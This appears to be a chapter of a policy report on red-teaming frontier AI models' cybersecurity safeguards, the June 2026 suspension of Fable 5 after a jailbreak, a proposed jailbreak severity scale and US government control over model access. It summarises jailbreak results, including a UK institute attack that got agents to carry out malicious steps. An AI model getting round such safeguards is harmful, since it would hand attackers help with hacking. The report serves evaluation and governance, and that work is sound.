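A classifier's error rates on stored examples are weak evidence of how well the whole system will cope with an attacker who keeps changing tactics. Before release, developers therefore organise red-teaming, in which people attack the system and report what gets through. After release, outsiders continue the testing, invited or not. Within three days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and the US government's response took the model offline for nearly three weeks.

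### Choosing the testers and the tasks

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls these protections "nascent" in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). Even so, developers tend to use the same kinds of testers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists internal red teams, bounties for outside researchers, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

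An internal team knows how the safeguards work and can run automated attacks on them continuously. Outside firms are more likely to try something the designers didn't think of. A bounty attracts more people than a company could hire, and a government institute has no commercial reason to favor release.

Testers need tasks that the model could do without its safeguards. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the safeguards or a lack of ability caused a failure. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware and breaking into a target system, and made them easy enough that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. It counted task-specific jailbreaks, which work on one task, separately from universal ones.

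### The tests of Fable 5

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes these tests of its cybersecurity safeguards:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
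| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five on another technique | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
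| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | About 5% of tasks completed |

Most of the recorded human effort went into attacking Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable. Anthropic said in its launch post that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, but the system card shows that participants spent most of those hours on the stand-in. It used the same classifier as Fable, with a probe trained on Opus's internal activations instead of Fable's. The result probably carries over to Fable, though nobody can be sure how well.

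The public bounty's figures also work out to an average of one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably quick variations on earlier ones. At that pace, the 2,000 submissions against Fable itself would have taken only about 20 hours.

Unlike bounty participants, Anthropic's automated attacker could automate its attacks through the API and return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. It used a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. SC Media reports that its success rates were 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. The tasks were mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server, so an occasional success doesn't mean the attacker could have run a serious operation.

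The UK institute made the most worrying progress. Within a few hours, its red team had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team had extended it to agents, which sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. When Anthropic released the model, the team could not yet get it to complete long attacks reliably, but was working on changes that might achieve this.

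The unnamed partner's perfect result looks much less reassuring next to this one. Fable resisted 30 publicly known jailbreaks, but a skilled team then wrote a new one in about an afternoon. Tests with known attacks mainly measure how well the system handles people who copy techniques from the internet.

Anthropic had said it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's partial success came close to that limit. But the institute warned against comparing Fable with other models based on the time and effort it spent, because the testing window was short and the institute had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

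The institute also tested what an attacker might be able to do with a complete jailbreak. An early version of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly secured business networks once it had access to them. No human defenders responded during the simulation, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

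### What "no universal jailbreak found" can establish

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−rT)

If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e⁻³, or about 5%. Finding none in that time is therefore good evidence that testers of this kind need more than about 333 hours per universal jailbreak, on average. The test can't distinguish an average of 500 hours from one of 500,000.

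Even 333 hours is not much for an organised group. Ten people working 40-hour weeks put in 400 hours a week. If they found universal jailbreaks at the rate of one per 333 hours, their chance of finding at least one in the first week would be

1 − e^(−400/333) ≈ 70%

To rule out a rate of one per 10,000 hours with the same confidence, a developer would need 30,000 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak.

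The calculation also wrongly treats every hour of testing as equal. According to CNAS, the UK institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A week of testing by a team like that may be more informative than a thousand hours from bounty hunters. Specialists had already broken a design for Anthropic's weapons classifiers that had survived a bounty programme.

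A clean test record also goes out of date, because attack techniques improve and each change the developer makes to a classifier leaves the system in use slightly different from the one the testers attacked. The record doesn't cover narrower jailbreaks either, and a criminal who wants ransomware needs only a jailbreak that works for ransomware.

Comparing systems is more informative than making absolute claims about one. If the same testers, with the same tasks and time, break one system much more often than another, the second is probably better protected against people like them. If testers fail to break a system, that also suggests an attacker will need skill or persistence, which gives account monitoring a chance to detect the attack.

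### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A 2025 report by Anthropic on its safeguards is an early example. It describes how the company vets users who are exempt from its classifiers, pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. It then presents red-team results as evidence that the protections work.

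Some of that evidence came from earlier versions of the classifiers, so the argument must also justify applying those results to the version on sale. Anthropic supplemented the earlier results with tests of the versions it was preparing to release.

For Fable 5, Anthropic's main claim about hacking is that the model gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. Its published argument can be broken into four steps:

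1. The classifiers catch harmful use by people who don't try to evade them.
2. Evading them takes skilled people a long time.
3. Monitoring detects successful evasion before anyone uses it at scale.
4. Anthropic can then close the gap quickly.

The first step has the best support. On ExploitBench, which tests the development of browser exploits, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, so the argument also has to cover what an agent can achieve before it is stopped.

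The second step is based on the red-team results, which support "days" better than "months" for an expert team. Anthropic has published much less evidence for the third step. Its 30-day data rule allows detection across many requests, but the company doesn't say what share of successful jailbreaks it detects.

The fourth step matters as much as the second. A rough measure of exposure is

exposure = jailbreaks found per year × days each one keeps working

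Halving the time it takes to fix a jailbreak reduces exposure as much as halving the number that attackers find. Anthropic promised in the system card to update its defences quickly if a public universal jailbreak appeared. A criminal group would have good reason to keep its jailbreak private, so that promise might not take effect until long after the first attack.

A useful safety case would also include, in advance, the criteria for stopping a release. If the UK institute had completed its long attacks a day before launch, outsiders would have had no published rule for judging whether Anthropic should delay.

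### Recent tests of OpenAI and Google models

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports one of the few comparisons of several companies' safeguards under identical conditions. In July, the non-profit, which tests AI models, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be bypassed for less than $300.

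The cost of bypassing a safeguard is a more practical measure than the hours it takes, because it can be compared with an attacker's budget. Almost anyone planning a serious attack could afford $300. FAR.AI's methods didn't break Fable or Sol. Other methods might, but the contrast with the other two models is large enough to be meaningful.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures, for newer models, on the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In a report dated 17 November, 1.4% of chemical weapons attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In a report dated 18 November, 5.7% of chemical weapons attempts and 6.2% of biological weapons attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

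On chemical weapons, about one attempt in 71 succeeded for Astra and one in 18 for Neon. Both rates would be high for an attacker who can try hundreds of times without losing the account, so monitoring is very important. A successful attempt may still produce an answer that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

The rates also depend heavily on which requests the testers choose. SecureBio found a rate of 17.1% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on biology, while Gray Swan found a much lower rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. Both can be correct, because the models, subjects and requests all differed.

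Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another public comparison on 1 December. Its index scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so a model that refuses everything cannot get a top score. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common jailbreak techniques. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so a high score on those parts may overstate a model's resistance. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, which makes its results harder for others to check.

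### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers alerted the officials themselves. CNAS says researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

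At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Most users had never shown the company ID. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish nationality.

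The government gave few reasons in public. Anthropic said the letter cited national security without explaining the specific concern. According to CNAS, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, called the finding narrow. The demonstration Anthropic had seen identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases, because every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses.

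On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company's first statement hadn't mentioned this. Anthropic also reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit.

On the public evidence, Anthropic seems right that this finding was minor. Officials may still have had reason to worry in the first few days, before anyone had established how far the technique could be extended, so a short suspension while experts found out could be defended. The nationality rule is harder to defend as a response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same technique.

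Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. During that time it also trained the classifier that now blocks the technique almost every time. The company says that in the few remaining cases, the answers may lack the detail an attacker would need. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

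The US government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The company also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, as part of a wider change in how the government treats frontier models.

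The fix also disrupted work for people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak, because the new classifier raised more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic published no figure for the increase. If the classifier wrongly flagged one more coding request in every 1,000, a programmer whose agent made 500 requests a day would get an extra interruption every other day on average.

The suspension also left defenders of critical infrastructure without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and some partners outside the first approved group waited longer. Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of depending on models that could disappear from the world market.

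Two months after the suspension ended, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws. Much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get was then available without one.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no shared way of judging how serious the jailbreak was. After restoring Fable, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

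The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
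- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, assessors can raise the provisional level, for example if the jailbreak exposes a serious new flaw in widely used software or will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

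The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been severe. The same behaviour today would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner now detects it.

This makes sense for judging what an attacker gains, but it could give developers across the industry less reason to fix jailbreaks. If one company sells a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers already have access to its abilities, so a jailbreak of a better-protected model would score lower. FAR.AI's results suggest that this could happen, since attackers could break two of the four models it tested for a few hundred dollars.

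CNAS proposes four criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three overlap heavily with Anthropic's. The main addition is depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single question from one that works throughout a long conversation or an agent's whole task. Depth would capture the UK institute's progress well, because the institute went from single answers to partial control of an agent in about two days.

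### Scoring the Amazon report

The Amazon report is a useful test of the scale, although some of the necessary facts aren't public. These scores are estimates based on the published accounts:

| Criterion | Probable score | Reason | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration | Whether the technique would also work on harder targets |
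| Breadth | Low | It revealed several vulnerabilities but produced only one exploit | How many other programs or kinds of attack it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | Medium or high | Anthropic describes little more than an ordinary request to review code | How much work separates the demonstration from a real attack |
| Discoverability | Low at first, then higher | The researchers took it to officials, but public descriptions followed | Whether other companies' researchers found the same technique |

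A capability gain of zero makes the result CJS-0 regardless of the other three rows. That fits Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor.

The zero is less well supported than it looks, because Anthropic compared other models with what Fable had produced in the report, while the criterion concerns what the technique could unlock. Testers could measure that only by using the jailbreak on problems that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 can't solve and seeing whether Fable solves them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

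Anthropic also says the other models "could" produce the same demonstration, but doesn't say how often they succeeded. SecurityBrief UK notes that a jailbreak can also count as severe under the framework if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. If Fable wrote the exploit on the first attempt and a weaker model needed 50 attempts, an assessor might reasonably give the jailbreak a point.

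That one point could change the result a great deal, because scoring would continue and the technique's apparent ease of use and any independent discoveries by other companies would start to count. Two careful assessors who disagree only about whether the capability gain is zero or slight could therefore end up more than one level apart. This is a flaw in a scale meant to settle arguments, because capability gain is the hardest part of it to judge.

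Anthropic's description of the exploit is also hard to reconcile with its own categories. The document that contains the scale lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable should block, yet the company had described the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak that reached only the safety margin. That description fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. The list makes no exception for easy exploits, though Anthropic could correctly argue that an exploit any small model can write poses little danger.

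None of the listed reasons for raising the level clearly applies. The vulnerabilities were already known, and Anthropic produced a fix within weeks. One reason that might apply is that a jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The UK institute was still developing its own attack in June, but no public evidence shows whether the two attacks would have worked together.

Anthropic drafted the scale during a dispute over this finding, and one of the scale's rules reduces the finding's score to zero. The rule is sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is not an emergency. Amazon was also involved in the drafting, which makes the scale harder to dismiss as self-serving. But the developer of a jailbroken model shouldn't be the only one to score the jailbreak.

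### What has become of the scale

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, has taken up the idea from Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's first three. The system was still a proposal more than four months after Anthropic first outlined its criteria.

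A CVSS-style score suits software flaws better than jailbreaks, partly because a patch usually removes a flaw from every computer that installs it. A new classifier makes a jailbreak less likely to work, but a small change to the technique may make it work again. Scores would therefore be more useful if assessors updated them after a fix and tested variations of the jailbreak as well as the original.

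Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to researchers who report jailbreaks but dispute the severity of the reports, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Since June, Anthropic has accepted reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, and it has said it will monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

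A shared scale won't resolve these disputes if each developer scores its own failures. CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on models from across the industry. This would provide the comparison that was missing from the Amazon case, and the testers would have no product to defend.

Such testers need access to the models, and developers can still withhold it. ITPro reports that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

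## Government control over who gets access

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their best hacking models. On 9 June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where firms that had long competed on talent and data now also needed access to models. Three days later, the US government showed it could take that access away when its export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the end of the month, officials were also influencing which customers got access.

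### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the suspension. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes its aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the framework should work roughly like this:

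1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this decision are classified.
2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners" that it has chosen together with the government.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. Everyone else could wait up to 30 days plus however long the partners have exclusive access, which the order does not limit.

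The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It instructs federal agencies and imposes no duties on developers, so a company that ignores the framework doesn't violate the order.

Another section of the order could widen access by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay.

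### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave the model to only about 20 customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) calls this the first time an American company launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose them and sent officials the names. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration had to approve them, and The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that it approved customers one at a time. Approval seems more likely, since OpenAI objected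 to the arrangement as a "government access process".

OpenAI had judged that Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 series, did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. Officials could reasonably want a closer look because, as OpenAI acknowledged, such tests can't cover every way someone might use the model or combine it with other tools.

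The case for limiting access to the rest of the series was weaker. The preview also covered Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI reported that all three models had improved at exploiting vulnerabilities, but the public explanation doesn't cover why Terra had to be limited to the same short list of customers as Sol.

On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The voluntary framework did not yet exist; the agencies had until 1 August to write it.

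### The August framework and the trusted-partner list

The agencies met that deadline and talks about the next steps were under way, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests, which are voluntary for developers, are meant to measure a model's offensive hacking ability before its wider release.

The administration did not publish the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it. In early November, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

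Keeping the tests classified makes sense, because a published set of hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to see why the rules for choosing trusted partners should be secret. A hospital or software company can't prepare an application if it doesn't know what officials want to see. Anthropic publishes what evidence it accepts for most of its cybersecurity tiers, which shows a programme can disclose its requirements and still reject applicants.

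The secrecy also encourages lobbying. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman noticed the missing criteria within a day of the order and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early. Large companies can afford to do that, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software probably can't.

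The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work they do. It also proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. The extra step would take time, but it would give someone outside the NSA a chance to catch mistakes.

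### Government involvement in Anthropic's programmes

The government also has a role in some of Anthropic's own access decisions. Anthropic chose the first Project Glasswing partners itself, but in August it was expanding the project "in collaboration with" the government, even though the export controls were gone. The expansion concentrated on critical infrastructure.

Anthropic also works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access, its highest cybersecurity tier. Anthropic says these reviews take longer than those for Red Team Access, partly because the government is involved. Its guidance mentions no government review for the two lower tiers, so the six-person firm testing a regional hospital should need only Anthropic's approval.

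It makes sense to consult the government about the highest tier because officials may know that a company is a front for a foreign intelligence service, or that an applicant has no authority over the power grid it wants to test. But "collaboration" could mean anything from a background check to a veto, and Anthropic doesn't say which agencies take part or what happens if they disagree with it.

The government also worked with Anthropic to develop the company's access programme for life scientists. The executive order doesn't cover this work, since its tests and definition of a covered model concern only hacking ability. The government's role therefore seems to rest on an agreement with Anthropic, the terms of which are not public.

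### What is law, what is voluntary and what is unpublished

| Measure | Legal status | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding until the government lifted them | The detailed security reasons |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary for developers | The framework, the tests and the threshold |
| Trusted-partner list | Voluntary for developers | The selection criteria and how long early access lasts |
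| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A request that OpenAI accepted | The customers' names and the reasons for approving them |
| Review of Specialized Access applications | A condition of Anthropic's programme | The agencies involved and whether they have a veto |
| Anthropic's biology programme | A partnership between Anthropic and the government | The government's powers over applications |

Only the export controls legally forced a company to restrict access. The other measures depend on companies' agreement, although a company may agree partly because it fears what would happen if it refused.

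### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission to sell a product and faces a penalty for selling it without permission. In the Lawfare article, Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the current arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, his more detailed account for the Center, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. The government forced Anthropic's models offline, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit a release. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased officials.

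People with different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, says that its author called the order an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed it, and that events in June proved that description correct.

The order's promise not to create mandatory licensing is narrow. It says only that the section on frontier models doesn't authorise licensing, and a later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls without breaching the order, although Conner calls the controls a "stark contradiction" of the promise.

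That reading helps the government in court, but it should worry developers, because the clause they might have relied on never protected them from a department using other powers to block a model. The order also states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company left off the trusted-partner list couldn't sue under the order alone.

Just Security adds that the order cites no statute that would allow a mandatory permit system, and expects courts would quickly block an attempt to create one without statutory authority. Export controls have a firmer legal basis, but they are designed to control which foreigners get a technology. This may explain why the government responded to a jailbreak with a rule about nationality.

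In June and early July, neither company could release its new models widely until officials agreed, which can fairly be called "licensing". The term fits the law less well. Most of the public evidence comes from those few weeks, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how much official approval has mattered for later models.

A proper licensing system would also give developers some protection, normally through published standards, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Developers currently face some of the pressure of licensing without these protections.

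### Testing models and choosing customers

Officials had a real danger to consider. AsiaOne reports that David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that the company had created "a cyber weapon". Sacks complained that this had alarmed everyone, but he saw "some truth to it".

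The order in which the government restored Anthropic's models suggests that officials put more trust in known customers than in classifiers. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that there were "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. His letter did not mention easing the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, for a short list of users, while the public still couldn't use the better-protected one.

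OpenAI objected to this kind of approval as a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad. But one of its executives told Politico that OpenAI would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, because no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. These positions are consistent, since a government can test whether a model is dangerous without deciding which customers may buy it.

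Anthropic called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer, with a transparent process so that defenders know what access they can rely on. Meanwhile, it voluntarily promised the government that it would provide staff and computing power for official testing, report significant jailbreaks, and share its threat intelligence before publishing it.

Both companies could benefit commercially from formal rules, because they can afford compliance work that smaller rivals can't. Just Security makes a similar criticism of the voluntary framework, which the order tells agencies to design "with AI developers" and no other group. Anthropic says it worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach.

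Critics of the administration object mainly to how much discretion it has. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. According to PYMNTS, he told Politico that the government had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed, which left an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

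The charge of favouritism is still mostly hypothetical. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened. But with no published criteria or list of reasons, outsiders would struggle to detect favouritism or to show that an honest decision was fair.

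The same article accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That would let officials act quickly on a serious jailbreak but require them to defend the decision afterwards.

### Defenders in allied countries

The Glasswing expansion that Anthropic announced on 2 June reached more than fifteen countries. The export controls cut off foreign users ten days later. By the end of June, some US organisations had regained access, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners.

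Allied defenders still benefit when an American company uses a restricted model to find and fix a flaw in software they also use. They benefit much less if their systems run on local software that no American partner has reason to check. For example, a German water company whose control system comes from a small German supplier would need someone with access to the model to examine that system.

The order doesn't require trusted partners to be American, but every organisation it directs agencies to help is domestic. Conner also asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute did not get early access to Mythos 5.1. This may be unrelated to the framework, but a connection is hard to rule out while the framework is secret.

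Most foreign security teams are better off now than they were in June. Anthropic accepts provincial and national identity cards for its cybersecurity programme, which suggests that applicants outside the United States can qualify for Defense Access. Foreign teams face the most difficulty at the highest tier. A European team that tests its country's power grid would have to tell Anthropic what it needs to attack and why the lower tiers aren't enough, and the US government would take part in the review. Some allied governments may not want another country to have that information.

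They may also be uneasy about the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence, getting powerful hacking models up to 30 days before trusted partners do. The order says that developers' agreements with the government should include limits on use, but the public can't see those limits.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, leaves the choice of users to the developer and doesn't require officials to approve individual customers. Its safety chapter lists staged access as one possible protection for the most capable models. A developer might give only vetted users access at first, expand access as it learns from monitoring, or delay releasing the model's parameters for download. The developer has to describe its protections in a report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it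 puts the model on the market.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign the voluntary code, which offers them one way to show that they comply. The Commission can evaluate a model, demand that a developer restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. These powers took effect in August 2026 under the Act's original timetable.

The European approach gives developers clearer rules than the American one, because both the code and the Act are public and a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. But it does little to guarantee access for European defenders. The code doesn't define a vetted user or require a developer to include anyone in Europe, so an American company could follow the code's example of staged access with a list of only American organisations.

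## Choosing between open, verified and closed access

A company or government can have good reasons to give a capability to everyone, to vetted users or to almost nobody. The best choice depends mainly on how much honest users would gain, how much harm attackers could do with the model that they couldn't do without it, and how long a restriction would work before a similar model became available elsewhere.

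### Lending a capability or handing it over

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes two ways of sharing a model. A developer can share it as information, by releasing a file that anyone can copy and change, or as a tool, by keeping the file and letting people use the model only in certain ways. Shevlane called the second approach structured access.

It requires two kinds of control. Controls on use, such as classifiers, identity checks and account reviews, determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model, or building a copy, to escape the controls on use. Anthropic's limits on distillation, for example, are meant to prevent reproduction.

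Releasing only part of the information is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Some people couldn't use it at all, while others found substitute code online and could generate text anyway. Shevlane points out that no amount of information lets a user do only the beneficial things.

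Structured access has only recently been extended to dual-use work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research needs, described proposals to authorise users for dual-use capabilities as "currently hypothetical". Two years later, both Anthropic and OpenAI were running programmes to do this.

Open access can mean either offering a capability to everyone through the developer's own service or publishing the model's parameters. The developer keeps its use controls only in the first case.

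### The case for open access

According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, when the Chinese developer Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should reach small security teams and open-source developers rather than stay under the control of a few companies with closed models. These defenders are the hardest for trusted-access programmes to serve.

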